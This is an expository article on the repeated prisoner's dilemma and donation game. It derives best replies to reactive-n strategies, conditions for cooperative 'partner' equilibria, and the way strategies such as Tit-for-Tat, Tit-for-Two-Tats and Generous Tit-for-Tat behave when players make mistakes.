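Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi prove that in every additive game, such as the donation game, a player facing a reactive-n strategy has a pure best reply that depends only on the player's own last n − 1 moves. The player can therefore remember less than the co-player and still play a best reply.

The proof starts from the fact that a cycle's payoff in an additive game depends only on which histories it visits, not on their order. In the running example, each visited history contributes three times the co-player's response to it, minus 1 if the history ends in C.

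Now suppose a cycle visits two histories that differ only in their oldest move, and the player cooperates after one and defects after the other. Both histories can lead to the same next nodes, so the player can swap the two moves. The swap splits the cycle into two shorter ones that together visit the same histories. The original payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the two shorter cycles, so one of them earns at least as much as the original. We keep that cycle and repeat the step if such a pair of histories remains. The cycle gets shorter each time, so the process ends with a cycle in which the last n − 1 moves determine the next one.

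In the n = 2 graph, a player who repeats CCD defects after CC and cooperates after DC. Swapping these two moves splits the cycle into steady cooperation, which passes through one history, and alternation, which passes through two. The payoff of CCD against p is therefore the weighted average 0.11/3 + 2 × 2.26/3 = 1.54, as in the table. CDD likewise splits into steady defection and alternation, and CCDD splits into all three, so none of these longer cycles can earn more than the best of C, D and CD.

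Lesigang and colleagues illustrate the proof with a reactive-3 co-player who cooperates with probability 0.1 after CCC, 0.2 after CCD, 0.3 after CDC and 0.4 after DCC, and never otherwise. A player who repeats CCCD visits exactly these four histories, defecting after CCC and cooperating after the other three. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player earns (3 × 1 − 3)/4 = 0 per round. If the player swaps the moves made after CCC and DCC, the cycle splits into steady cooperation, which earns −0.7, and CCD, which earns 0.23. Repeating CCD therefore earns more than repeating CCCD, and it requires only two rounds of memory.

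For n = 1 the player needs no memory at all, so either ALLC or ALLD is a best reply to any reactive-1 strategy. This fits the result described earlier that, against a reactive-1 player in an additive game, only the other player's overall frequencies matter. (The introduction to the 2026 paper by Lesigang and colleagues states the theorem with n moves instead of n − 1, which is true but weaker.)

The cycles to check in the donation game are those of the graph for n − 1:

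| n | Pure self-reactive strategies | With opening moves | Cycles in the general game | Cycles in the donation game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 256 | 2,048 | 19 | 6 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,048,576 | 179 | 19 |
| 5 | about 4.3 × 10⁹ | about 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 30,176 | 179 |

If we again leave out steady cooperation, a nice strategy in the donation game has to satisfy 1 inequality for n = 1, 2 for n = 2, 5 for n = 3 and at most 18 for n = 4. Glynatsi and colleagues had already found the numbers for n = 2 and n = 3 by calculation. For n = 3, they compared all 256 candidates and got nine distinct conditions, four of which followed from the other five. The splitting argument explains why those four are redundant. Lesigang leaves open whether all the cycles in the general game are necessary, meaning that each is the only best cycle in some game against some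 reactive co-player.

In games that aren't additive, a best reply may need to track all of the player's own last n moves. Take Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0) and a co-player who uses (1, 0.5). Always cooperating earns 3 per round, and so does always defecting (5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5). An alternator earns 5 when defecting, because the co-player has just seen a C, and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 when cooperating. This averages 3.25, so the best reply depends on the player's own last move. Lesigang's counterexample, in which an alternator meets TFT, has the payoffs T = 6, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. Because S exceeds P, that game is not a prisoner's dilemma under the usual definition.

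### Best replies are usually not reactive

The best reply to a reactive strategy often lies outside the reactive family. Glynatsi and colleagues matched the reactive strategy p = (0.37, 0.89, 0.95, 0.23) with many random opponents and plotted both players' payoffs. The payoffs with memory-2 and self-reactive-2 opponents covered the same region, while those with reactive-2 opponents covered a smaller one.

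The best reply to p is to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which earns 2.26. No other cycle earns more than 1.74, so a strategy can average 2.26 only if it alternates in almost every round. A reactive player can't do this against p, however many of the co-player's moves they remember, because those moves don't show whether to cooperate or defect next. For example, an unbroken run of C by the co-player can come before a round in which the player should cooperate or one in which they should defect, but a reactive player must respond to it the same way in both cases. TFT earns about 1.23 against p, and anti-tit-for-tat about 1.39.

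An equilibrium test that compares a reactive strategy only with other reactive strategies could therefore miss the most profitable deviation. Evolutionary simulations in which all new strategies are reactive have the same problem. A population may resist every new strategy in the simulation and still be exploitable by one that alternates between cooperation and defection.

### When the co-player's moves matter

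If the co-player's strategy also depends on their own past moves, a player who ignores those moves can lose a lot. Suppose the co-player uses Win-Stay Lose-Shift and makes the wrong move with probability 0.01. This co-player intends to cooperate whenever both players made the same move in the last round. If the player doesn't respond to the co-player's moves, a single mistake therefore reverses all the co-player's later moves until the next mistake. In the long run, the co-player cooperates in exactly half of rounds against any such player, whatever sequence of moves that player follows and however much of it they remember. The player can then earn at most 1.5, by always defecting.

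A player who uses Win-Stay Lose-Shift without mistakes earns about 1.95 against the same co-player. After the co-player defects by mistake, both players defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Press and Dyson's result still applies, so some memory-1 strategy is a best reply, but it has to take the co-player's last move into account. Lesigang and colleagues note that the one-round reduction in memory for additive games also fails against general memory-n strategies.

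The player must also know which strategy the co-player is using. Suppose the co-player secretly chooses between ALLC and TFT by tossing a coin before the game. Both are reactive-1 strategies, but a player who ignores the co-player's moves can expect at most 2, by always cooperating. It is better to defect once and watch the response. If the co-player retaliates, the player cooperates from then on and averages 2. Otherwise the player keeps defecting and averages 3, so the expected payoff is 2.5. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2026) discusses how hard it is to compute best replies to mixtures of strategies with limited memory.

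Finally, the co-player's memory must be finite. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents who respond only to how often the player has made each move. One such opponent always chooses the move that would have earned the most against the player's past moves. If this opponent counts only recent rounds, the player can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff by repeating a short cycle of moves. If the opponent counts the whole history, no short cycle comes close in some games of fixed length.

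Ahmadi and colleagues construct such a game from prime numbers. The player earns something only if the opponent chooses one particular move, and the opponent does so only when the player's past moves balance exactly. Each of the player's moves shifts the balance by a different prime, so the first exact balance takes at least as many rounds as the product of all but one of the primes. To earn anything, the player has to follow a long plan rather than repeat a few moves.

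## Which of these strategies sustain full cooperation

A nice strategy is a partner if no co-player can average more than b − c (2 in the running example) against it. Defecting once saves the co-player c. The defection then stays in a reactive-n player's memory for n rounds, and in each of those rounds it can make that player less likely to cooperate. The strategy is a partner if the benefits a co-player loses always add up to at least the costs saved.

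### What a defection has to cost

Suppose a co-player repeats a sequence of m moves, d of which are defections. Let A be the sum of the reactive player's cooperation probabilities over those m rounds. The co-player earns bA − c(m − d) per repetition, while steady cooperation would have earned m(b − c). The sequence therefore brings no gain if

b(m − A) ≥ cd.

The left side is the benefit the co-player misses because the reactive player doesn't always cooperate. The right side is the cost the co-player saves by defecting. Over the whole sequence, the reactive player's cooperation probabilities must fall short of 1 by a total of at least c/b (1/3 in the running example) for each defection. Only a few short sequences need checking, because one of them is always a best reply.

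Glynatsi and colleagues state the same requirement as a limit on averages. If a fraction f of the co-player's moves are defections, the reactive player's average probability of cooperating can be at most 1 − f × c/b.

### One round of memory

With n = 1 in the donation game, constant defection is the only sequence to check. A reactive-1 strategy is a partner if p(C) = 1 and p(D) ≤ 1 − c/b, a condition that Glynatsi and colleagues credit to earlier work by Akin. In the running example, p(D) can range from 0 (TFT) to 2/3 (GTFT). At p(D) = 0.7, a constant defector would earn 2.1, more than the 2 earned by cooperating.

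GTFT is the limiting case because it gives every co-player exactly b − c. If the co-player cooperates at rate x, the co-player's average payoff is

b[x + (1 − c/b)(1 − x)] − cx = (b − c)x + (b − c)(1 − x) = b − c.

A co-player therefore has no incentive either to cooperate with GTFT or to defect against it. TFT gives a much stronger incentive to cooperate, since a co-player who cooperates at rate x against it earns an average payoff of 2x.

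### Two rounds of memory

A reactive-2 strategy with cooperative opening moves is a partner in the donation game exactly when

- p(CC) = 1,
- (p(CD) + p(DC))/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b), and
- p(DD) ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the two limits are 5/6 and 2/3. The condition on p(DD) again ensures that a co-player cannot gain by always defecting.

The middle condition comes from comparing the alternator with steady cooperation. Over two rounds, the alternator earns a total of (p(CD) + p(DC))b − c, while steady cooperation earns 2(b − c). The alternator earns no more than steady cooperation if p(CD) + p(DC) ≤ 2 − c/b, and dividing by 2 gives the condition.

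The alternator's condition also deters a co-player who defects only once in a long run of cooperation. The reactive player sees that defection first as CD and then as DC, so the co-player loses a total of b(1 − p(CD)) + b(1 − p(DC)). This loss is at least c exactly when the condition holds.

Only the sum of p(CD) and p(DC) matters, so a partner can punish a defection immediately, one round late, or partly in each round. GTFT is (1, 2/3, 1, 2/3) as a reactive-2 strategy, and its delayed version is (1, 1, 2/3, 2/3). Both meet the two limits exactly, as does every strategy on the line between them. Against any strategy on this line, steady cooperation, steady defection and alternation each earn 2. Every longer sequence earns a weighted average of those three payoffs, so every co-player earns 2.

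The nice reactive-2 strategies form a cube with axes p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD). The partners make up a fraction (1 − c/b)(1 − c²/(2b²)) of its volume, or 63% in the running example.

### Three rounds of memory

For n = 3, a partner needs p(CCC) = 1 and must satisfy five inequalities, each from a different repeating sequence:

| Co-player repeats | Condition | Limit with b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| D | p(DDD) ≤ 1 − c/b | 2/3 |
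| CD | (p(CDC) + p(DCD))/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b) | 5/6 |
| CCD | (p(CCD) + p(CDC) + p(DCC))/3 ≤ 1 − c/(3b) | 8/9 |
| CDD | (p(CDD) + p(DCD) + p(DDC))/3 ≤ 1 − 2c/(3b) | 7/9 |
| CCDD | (p(CCD) + p(CDD) + p(DCC) + p(DDC))/4 ≤ 1 − c/(2b) | 5/6 |

Each left side is the average response to the histories that the sequence produces. For example, repeating CDD produces the histories CDD, DDC and DCD in turn. Two thirds of the co-player's moves are defections, so the average response can be at most 1 − (2/3)(1/3) = 7/9.

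The text of the preprint gives the last three sequences as CCD, DCC and DDCC. CCD and DCC are the same cycle started at different points, and the published paper replaces DCC with CDD.

A strategy can pass most of these tests and still fail. One example cooperates if at least two of the co-player's last three moves were C, and defects otherwise. It passes the tests for D, CD, CDD and CCDD. But a co-player who repeats CCD always has two C's among the last three moves, so the reactive player always cooperates, and the co-player averages 3 − 2/3 = 2.33.

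If a strategy ignores the oldest of the three moves, these conditions reduce to those for n = 2. In the CCD row, for instance, p(DCC) becomes p(CC), which is 1, leaving the limit on p(CD) + p(DC).

### Counting strategies with any length of memory

Glynatsi and colleagues find a simple rule for counting strategies in the donation game, whatever the value of n. A counting strategy that opens with cooperation is a partner exactly when r(n) = 1 and

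r(n − k) ≤ 1 − (k/n)(c/b) for every k from 1 to n.

Each remembered defection lowers the maximum permitted cooperation probability by c/(nb). With b = 3, c = 1 and n = 3, each step is 1/9, so the limits are 8/9 after one defection, 7/9 after two and 2/3 after three. With n = 10, each step is 1/30, but a defection lowers the co-player's expected payoff for ten rounds. At the limits, the co-player's expected loss is b × c/(nb) = c/n in each of n rounds, for a total of c, which equals what the co-player saved by defecting.

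To see that the limits are necessary, suppose a co-player repeats a sequence of k cooperative moves followed by n − k defections. Any n consecutive moves then contain exactly k cooperative ones, so the reactive player cooperates with probability r(k) in every round, and the co-player averages r(k)b − (k/n)c. For this average to be at most b − c, r(k) can't exceed 1 − ((n − k)/n)(c/b), which is the limit for n − k defections.

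The limits are also sufficient, because no other co-player can do better than these simple ones:

1. For any co-player, let u(k) be the long-run share of rounds in which the co-player's last n moves include exactly k C's.
2. The reactive player's cooperation rate is the sum of u(k)r(k) over all k.
3. The co-player's own cooperation rate is the sum of u(k)k/n, because each move belongs to n successive histories.
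4. The co-player's average payoff is therefore the sum of u(k)[r(k)b − (k/n)c].
5. The limits keep every bracket at or below b − c. The shares u(k) add up to 1, so the average payoff can't exceed b − c either.

These steps don't restrict how the co-player chooses moves. Glynatsi and colleagues stress that the strategies remain equilibria against co-players who respond to the order of moves or remember more than n rounds. But the proof depends on the donation game, where the two players' overall cooperation rates determine their payoffs.

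If a strategy meets every limit exactly, every bracket and every co-player's payoff equal b − c. For n = 1 this strategy is GTFT. For n = 2 it is (1, 5/6, 5/6, 2/3), the midpoint between GTFT and its delayed version.

### The familiar strategies

The table gives the verdict on each familiar strategy with b = 3 and c = 1:

| Strategy | Earns against itself | Most a co-player can earn | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
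| TFT | 2 | 2 | Partner |
| Delayed TFT | 2 | 2 | Partner |
| 2TFT | 2 | 2 | Partner |
| GTFT | 2 | 2 | Partner, at the limit |
| TF2T | 2 | 2.5 | Nice, but not an equilibrium |
| 2TF2T | 2 | 2.5 | Nice, but not an equilibrium |
| TF3T | 2 | 2.67 | Nice, but not an equilibrium |
| ALLC | 2 | 3 | Nice, but not an equilibrium |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | Equilibrium, but not nice |

TFT and 2TFT are partners whenever b exceeds c. The limit on p(CD) + p(DC) is 2 − c/b, which is then greater than 1. The sum is 1 for TFT and 0 for 2TFT. nTFT is also a partner for every n, because it never cooperates when it remembers a defection.

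TF2T does not sustain full cooperation for any b and c, because a co-player who alternates between cooperating and defecting receives b in every round but loses c in only half of them. The gain from defecting grows with longer memory, since a co-player who cooperates only once every n rounds averages b − c/n against TFnT.

A small change, to (1, 5/6, 5/6, 0), turns TF2T into a partner. The new strategy punishes an isolated defection with probability 1/6 in each of the next two rounds. About 69% of such defections still go unpunished, but an alternator now earns 3 × 5/6 − 1/2 = 2, the same as a steady cooperator. Another possibility is (1, 2/3, 1, 0), which punishes an isolated defection immediately with probability 1/3 and otherwise ignores it. The necessary change is smaller when cooperation is more valuable. With b = 10 and c = 1, (1, 0.95, 0.95, 0) is enough.

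TFT is the only pure reactive-1 partner. TFT, delayed TFT and 2TFT are the only pure reactive-2 partners, whatever the values of b and c. With three rounds of memory, 39 of the 256 pure strategies satisfy the five inequalities for a partner if b is at least 2c, and 23 do if b is smaller. For instance, a player who cooperates only after CCC, CDD and DDC is a partner only if b is at least 2c. A co-player who repeats CDD against this player receives b in two rounds out of three and loses c in one. This earns more than steady cooperation if b is less than 2c.

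Any nice strategy, including ALLC, earns b − c against a partner strategy. A partner strategy is therefore never the unique best reply to itself, and the co-player gains nothing by choosing one over another nice strategy.

### Other prisoner's dilemmas

In the general prisoner's dilemma, average payoffs depend on which moves the two players make in the same round, so more of the co-player's repeated sequences lead to separate conditions. Glynatsi and colleagues derive five inequalities for a nice reactive-2 strategy. The table gives these inequalities in general form and for Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), and shows what a co-player earns against TF2T by repeating each sequence.

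| Co-player repeats | Condition | With Axelrod's payoffs | Payoff against TF2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (T − P)p(DD) ≤ R − P | 4p(DD) ≤ 2 | 1 |
| CD | (T − P)p(DC) + (R − S)p(CD) ≤ 2R − S − P | 4p(DC) + 3p(CD) ≤ 5 | 4 |
| CCD | (R − S)(p(CD) + p(DC)) ≤ 3R − 2S − T | 3(p(CD) + p(DC)) ≤ 4 | 3.67 |
| CDD | (T − P)(p(CD) + p(DC)) + (R − S)p(DD) ≤ 3R − S − 2P | 4(p(CD) + p(DC)) + 3p(DD) ≤ 7 | 3.33 |
| CCDD | (T − P)p(CD) + (R − S)(p(DC) + p(DD)) ≤ 4R − 2S − T − P | 4p(CD) + 3(p(DC) + p(DD)) ≤ 6 | 3.25 |

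The preprint misprints p(DC) as p(CD) in the second bracket of the CCDD condition. The payoff list in its proof has the correct terms.

Each inequality compares the payoff from a sequence with that from steady cooperation, which earns R per round. For example, an alternator cooperates when the reactive player has just seen CD, and expects S + (R − S)p(CD). After DC it defects, and expects P + (T − P)p(DC). Requiring these two payoffs to sum to at most 2R gives the CD condition. With donation-game payoffs, T − P and R − S both equal b, so the CD and CCD conditions are the same, and the CDD and CCDD conditions add no further restriction.

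TF2T fails four of the five tests with Axelrod's payoffs. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating does best against it, earning 5 and 3 in turn for an average of 4 per round, while steady cooperation earns 3. Only steady defection earns less than cooperation.

The most profitable deviation from TF2T doesn't determine how far the strategy has to change to become a partner. For example, (1, q, q, 0) cooperates with probability q after a single remembered defection. With q = 0.7, an alternator averages 2.95 against it, but a co-player who repeats CCD averages 3.07. The strategy is a partner only if q is at most 2/3, compared with 5/6 in the running example. Whenever T + S is at least R + P, as it is here, any strategy that passes the CCD test also passes the CD test.

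For n = 1, a partner's p(D) can't exceed (R − P)/(T − P), or steady defection would earn more against it than full cooperation. It also can't exceed 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), or alternation would earn more. GTFT sets p(D) to the smaller of these limits. With Axelrod's payoffs they are 1/2 and 1/3, so GTFT cooperates after a defection with probability 1/3. Alternating was the best reply to (1, 0.5) with these payoffs because 0.5 is above the second limit but not the first.

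TFT and its delayed versions are partners in every prisoner's dilemma that satisfies 2R > T + S. They always earn the same long-run payoff as the co-player, so if a co-player averaged more than R, the two together would average more than 2R per round, which no pair of moves gives. 2TFT also passes all five tests in every such game, because its three entries after a defection are 0 and the tests' right sides are positive. So partners exist in all these games, and for every length of memory, since delayed TFT can have any delay.

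### All equilibria with one round of memory

Partners are only some of the symmetric equilibria. In 1990, Nowak identified the symmetric equilibria among reactive-1 strategies for the two-move prisoner's dilemma. In June 2026, Lesigang and colleagues described all of them for additive games with any finite number of moves.

They sort the equilibria by which moves two players with the same strategy use against each other in the long run. A strategy is an equilibrium exactly when there is a set of moves for which these conditions hold:

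1. After any move in the set, the strategy responds only with moves in the set.
2. If the long-run outcome depends on the opening, the opening leads to moves in the set.
3. Every co-player who constantly repeats one move from the set earns the same payoff.
4. No co-player who constantly repeats a move outside the set earns more.

Lesigang and colleagues call these "S-supporting" equilibria, where S is the set of moves, not the sucker's payoff. If several sets satisfy the conditions, they assign the equilibrium to the smallest.

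The proof uses the result that, against a reactive-1 player in an additive game, a co-player's payoff depends only on how often it uses each move. A strategy's payoff against itself is therefore an average of what constant co-players would earn against it, weighted by how often the strategy uses each move against itself. Some constant co-player always earns the highest possible payoff, so the strategy matches that payoff only if every move it uses would also earn it if played constantly. Checking this requires only linear equations and inequalities, and avoids calculating the strategy's payoff against itself, which is normally the hard part. When the condition holds, any co-player who uses only those moves is playing a best reply, however they mix or order them.

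In the donation game the possible sets are {C}, {D} and {C, D}. With b = 3 and c = 1, the corresponding equilibria form a continuous path across the square of reactive-1 strategies:

- The strategies for {C} are the partners, from TFT at (1, 0) to GTFT at (1, 2/3).
- The strategies for {C, D} lie on the line p(C) − p(D) = 1/3, between GTFT and (1/3, 0). Each gives every co-player the same payoff, 3p(D). For example, two players who use (2/3, 1/3) each cooperate half the time and earn 1.
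- The strategies for {D} run from (1/3, 0) to ALLD at (0, 0). They cooperate too rarely after a C for a co-player to gain by cooperating.

GTFT also gives every co-player the same payoff, but it belongs with the partners because two GTFT players settle on C alone.

Adding a third move makes other outcomes possible. In one example from Lesigang and colleagues, players can also choose moderate cooperation, M. Suppose M costs 0.5 and gives the co-player 2, while C costs 1 and gives 3. A player who opens with C and then copies the co-player's last move is a partner. Opening with M and then copying is not an equilibrium, because two such players earn 1.5 each, and either could earn 2 by always choosing C. But if players answer both C and M with M, and D with D, mutual moderation is an equilibrium. Always choosing C would then earn only 1, because it costs more than M and still gets M in return.

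The third move can also be a punishment that harms the co-player at a cost to the punisher. Lesigang and colleagues show that two players can't punish each other constantly in equilibrium, because a player who switched to D would save the cost of punishing and could receive no worse response than the punishment they already get. But the option makes full cooperation easier to sustain. If the punishment takes 2 from a defector, a partner can respond to a defection by cooperating with probability up to 4/5 and punishing otherwise. Without the option, the limit is 2/3.

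With m moves there are up to 2ᵐ − 1 classes, although some are empty in a given game. A reactive-1 strategy has m(m − 1) free parameters, of which at most (s − 1)² + (m − s)(m − 1) remain free in a class whose players use s of the moves. With ten moves, up to 81 of the 90 parameters remain free if players settle on one move or use all ten, but at most 61 if they use five or six. Full cooperation, in which players settle on one move, therefore belongs to one of the largest kinds of class, as do strategies that make every co-player's payoff the same.

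### Equilibria with longer memory

With two or more rounds of memory, knowing which moves two players use is no longer enough. For example, the reactive-2 strategy (0, 1, 0, 0) cooperates only when the co-player has just started defecting. Two players who use it and open with C and then D will alternate in step, earning 2 and 0 for an average of 1. In the running example, steady defection earns 0 against this strategy, steady cooperation earns −1 and alternation earns 1, so the strategy is an equilibrium. Both players use C and D, yet a co-player who uses only C earns much less than one who alternates. With one round of memory, every mixture of C and D would have earned the same.

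Glynatsi and colleagues also characterise "defector strategies", the reactive-n equilibria that lead to permanent mutual defection. For n = 2 in the donation game, the sequence test requires p(DD) = 0, p(CC) ≤ c/b and p(CD) + p(DC) ≤ c/b. In the running example, defectors fill 1/54 of the cube with p(DD) = 0, while partners fill 34/54 of the cube with p(CC) = 1. With one round of memory, the fractions are 1/3 for defectors and 2/3 for partners. Glynatsi and colleagues find that partners fill the larger volume when c/b is small enough, and that their advantage grows with n.

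The finite test for an equilibrium works for any n, but only the n = 1 equilibria have a complete description. Partners are easier to describe because two of them always earn b − c against each other. When players mix C and D, their payoff depends on the order of both players' moves, and calculating it generally requires the full matrix with 4ⁿ rows. Lesigang and colleagues leave open whether richer strategy classes or non-additive games allow a shortcut like the weighted average they use for reactive-1 strategies.

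## What happens after a mistake or a deviation

TFT and 2TFT sustain full cooperation only if neither player ever makes a mistake. In an implementation error, a player intends one move but makes the other, and both players see the move actually made. If each move has a small probability ε of such an error, the ranking of the strategies changes almost completely.

### One accidental defection

Two players with the same strategy have cooperated for many rounds when player 1 defects by mistake. If nobody makes another mistake, the game continues as follows, with player 1's move first in each pair:

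| Strategy of both players | Mistake | 1 round later | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | CD |
| TF2T | DC | CC | CC | CC | CC | CC |
| 2TFT | DC | CD | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| Delayed TFT | DC | CC | CD | CC | DC | CC |

With TFT, player 2 retaliates one round after the mistake. Player 1, who has already gone back to cooperating, copies the retaliation in the next round, and the two take turns defecting forever. Each player's payoff alternates between 3 and −1, averaging 1 per round instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation.

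Two TF2T players don't respond to a single mistaken defection, because neither sees two defections in a row. The mistake affects their payoffs only in the round in which it happens.

A mistake does the most damage when both players use 2TFT. Two rounds after player 1 defects by mistake, both players defect, because player 2 is in the second round of its punishment and player 1 has begun to punish player 2 for the first. From then on each always has a recent defection to punish, so they never cooperate again.

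Delayed TFT also produces an endless echo, but the defections occur half as often. Each player defects in one round out of four, and the average payoff is 1.5.

### The long run with rare mistakes

Two TFT players eventually each cooperate in half of all rounds, however rare their mistakes are. A player cooperates either by copying a C correctly or by copying a D wrongly. If each player cooperates in a share x of rounds and makes a mistake with probability ε, then x = (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x). For any positive ε, the only solution is x = 1/2.

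When two TFT players meet, a mistake during mutual cooperation starts an alternation in which they take turns defecting. A mistake during the alternation leads to mutual cooperation or mutual defection with equal probability, and a mistake during mutual defection restarts the alternation. The error rate determines only how fast the pair moves between these states. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that TFT's performance drops sharply even at arbitrarily low noise levels.

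Mistakes reduce cooperation less in a short game. With ε = 0.01, two TFT players who open with C each cooperate in about 81% of the first 50 rounds, and with ε = 0.001 in about 97%. If players sometimes defected by mistake but never cooperated by mistake, two TFT players would eventually defect forever.

TF2T's advantage is that cooperation is hard to disrupt and easy to restore. Starting from full cooperation, two TF2T players need at least four mistakes close together to fall into lasting mutual defection, such as both defecting by mistake in two successive rounds. A single accidental C then restores cooperation. The co-player no longer sees two defections in a row and cooperates for two rounds, which leads the player who made the mistake to cooperate too.

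The numbers are reversed for 2TFT, where one mistake destroys cooperation and it takes at least four to rebuild it. If players are as likely to defect by mistake as to cooperate by mistake, swapping C and D turns a game between two TF2T players into one between two 2TFT players, so the cooperation rates in the two games add up to 1. The same swap leaves TFT and delayed TFT unchanged, which also explains why they cooperate exactly half the time.

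| Strategy | Cooperation with itself, ε = 0.01 | Payoff with itself | Partner without mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF2T | 99.0% | 1.98 | No |
| GTFT | 98.5% | 1.97 | Yes |
| TFT | 50% | 1 | Yes |
| Delayed TFT | 50% | 1 | Yes |
| 2TFT | 1.0% | 0.02 | Yes |

Tit-for-Two-Tat (TF2T) copes best with mistakes among the familiar strategies, but it fails the equilibrium test. A player who alternates between cooperating and defecting, and who also makes mistakes 1% of the time, still averages 2.44 against TF2T, well above the 1.98 that TF2T earns against itself. The three pure partners with two rounds of memory are the ones that do very badly when players make mistakes.

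### Generosity as a remedy

Molander proposed adding some unconditional generosity, which he found could be done without risking exploitation. For example, a player who copies the co-player's last move but forgives one defection in ten uses the reactive-1 strategy (1, 0.1). With an error rate of ε = 0.01, two such players cooperate in 91.5% of rounds, compared with 50% for two Tit-for-Tat players.

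In the running example, GTFT forgives a defection with probability 2/3, so each defection provokes another with probability 1/3. One mistake therefore leads to an average of 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2 further defections before both players cooperate again.

No reactive-n partner can do better than this. A partner has to answer the co-player's defections with at least c/b as many of its own, which is 1/3 here. If two players with the same partner strategy each defect in a share d of rounds, each must intend to defect in at least d/3 of them. Adding the mistakes gives

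d ≥ ε + (1 − 2ε)d/3.

With ε = 0.01, d is at least 1.49% for a partner, and GTFT meets this bound exactly. TF2T has a d closer to 1%, but only because it punishes too little to be a partner. Being safe from exploitation therefore reduces cooperation by about half a percentage point.

The partner conditions assume that nobody makes mistakes. Glynatsi and colleagues find that when mistakes are vanishingly rare, almost all partners remain approximate Nash equilibria. A player may still gain by deviating, but the gain shrinks towards zero with the error rate ε. For example, a steady cooperator earns more against the strategy (1, 0.1) than that strategy earns against itself, because the cooperator never retaliates. The gain is 0.12 per round when ε = 0.01 and 0.015 when ε = 0.001.

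Small errors change a strategy's cooperation probabilities only slightly, so the most that anyone can earn against a partner stays close to 2. If two players with that strategy always return to cooperation, their own payoff also stays close to 2, so neither can gain much by switching to another strategy.

The qualification "almost all" is needed because TFT, delayed TFT and 2TFT don't return to mutual cooperation after a mistake when each plays against itself. As ε goes to 0, a steady cooperator's payoff against any of them approaches 2, but TFT and delayed TFT earn only 1 against themselves, and 2TFT earns close to 0.

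### Equilibria when mistakes don't vanish

The requirements are much stricter when the error rate is fixed and positive. If a player in the donation game uses a reactive-1 strategy whose degree of reciprocity, with mistakes included, is r, then one more cooperative move by the co-player lowers the co-player's payoff by 1 in that round and raises it by 3r in the next.

- If r is greater than 1/3, the only best reply is to intend C in every round. But a player who does that isn't responding to the co-player, so r would be 0. No such strategy can be a best reply to itself.
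- If r is less than 1/3, the only best reply is to intend D in every round, so the equilibrium is ALLD.
- If r is exactly 1/3, every co-player earns the same, and the strategy is an equilibrium.

The last kind of strategy is an equalizer. Without mistakes, the equilibria that Lesigang and colleagues assign to the set {C, D} are equalizers, and mistakes make players use both moves. ALLD is an exception only because its C's are accidental, so no player could choose to avoid them.

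Mistakes make GTFT's responses to cooperation and defection less different, so the gap between p(C) and p(D) must grow from 1/3 to 1/(3(1 − 2ε)) for GTFT to stay in this class. With ε = 0.01 and p(C) = 1, the player forgives a defection with probability 0.660 instead of 0.667, and every co-player then earns 1.97.

Glynatsi and colleagues describe all reactive-n equalizers in the donation game with errors. For n = 1, GTFT is the only one that can sustain cooperation. For n ≥ 2, there are also versions of GTFT that punish with some delay. With two rounds of memory and ε = 0.01, (1, 0.66, 1, 0.66) punishes immediately, (1, 1, 0.66, 0.66) punishes one round later, and (1, 0.83, 0.83, 0.66) splits the punishment equally between the two rounds. All three cooperate in 98.5% of rounds when playing against themselves, so the delay does not reduce cooperation.

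No one knows whether there are any other partners at positive error rates. The argument for n = 1 works because a single number, r, determines the best reply. With longer memories, the best reply can also depend on a player's own recent moves, and nobody has ruled out a strategy that is a best reply to itself without being an equalizer.

### What a player loses by ignoring their own moves

In the TFT trace, player 2's first defection is a response to player 1's mistake. A reactive player 1 can't know that, because it looks only at player 2's moves, and these are a run of cooperation followed by a D, just as if player 2 had defected for no reason. Player 1 must respond in the same way in both cases, so a strategy that punishes unprovoked defections also punishes justified ones. Remembering more of player 2's moves doesn't help, because they don't show why player 2 defected.

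The remaining options are to forgive often enough for the echo to fade, or to look at both players' moves. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) used tournaments, ecological simulation and theoretical analysis to compare three approaches: adding generosity to a reciprocating strategy, adding contrition, and using Pavlov, another name for Win-Stay Lose-Shift. Wu and Axelrod found that generous TFT was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, while contrite TFT was even better at restoring cooperation quickly with players who had.

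Contrite Tit-for-Tat keeps track of each player's standing, which starts out good. A player loses good standing by defecting, unless the defection punishes a co-player in bad standing, and regains it by cooperating. The strategy defects only when its own player is in good standing and the co-player isn't. If both players use it and one defects by mistake, that player cooperates in the next round while the other defects as punishment, and then both return to cooperation.

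Other rules use the two histories differently:

| Rule used by both players | Moves from the mistake onwards | Defections in total | Cooperation with itself, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite TFT | DC, CD, CC | 2 | 98.0% |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | DC, DD, CC | 3 | 97.1% |
| TFT-ATFT | DC, DD, CD, CC | 4 | about 96% |
| All-or-none, two rounds | DC, DD, DD, CC | 5 | 95.2% |

According to Ueda, the memory-2 strategy TFT-ATFT normally plays TFT and switches to anti-tit-for-tat when it detects an error. It returns to TFT after both players cooperate or after the co-player defects alone twice. Correcting the error takes three rounds but leaves the players even, because each exploits the other once.

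Contrition depends on the players agreeing about what happened. Suppose player 1 cooperates but player 2 mistakes the move for a defection. Player 2 punishes, and player 1 sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates. Player 2 considers that retaliation unjustified, and the two take turns defecting forever, as two TFT players would. Win-Stay Lose-Shift recovers from the same misperception. Player 2 defects, both players defect in the next round because their moves differed, and then both cooperate again.

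### All-or-none strategies

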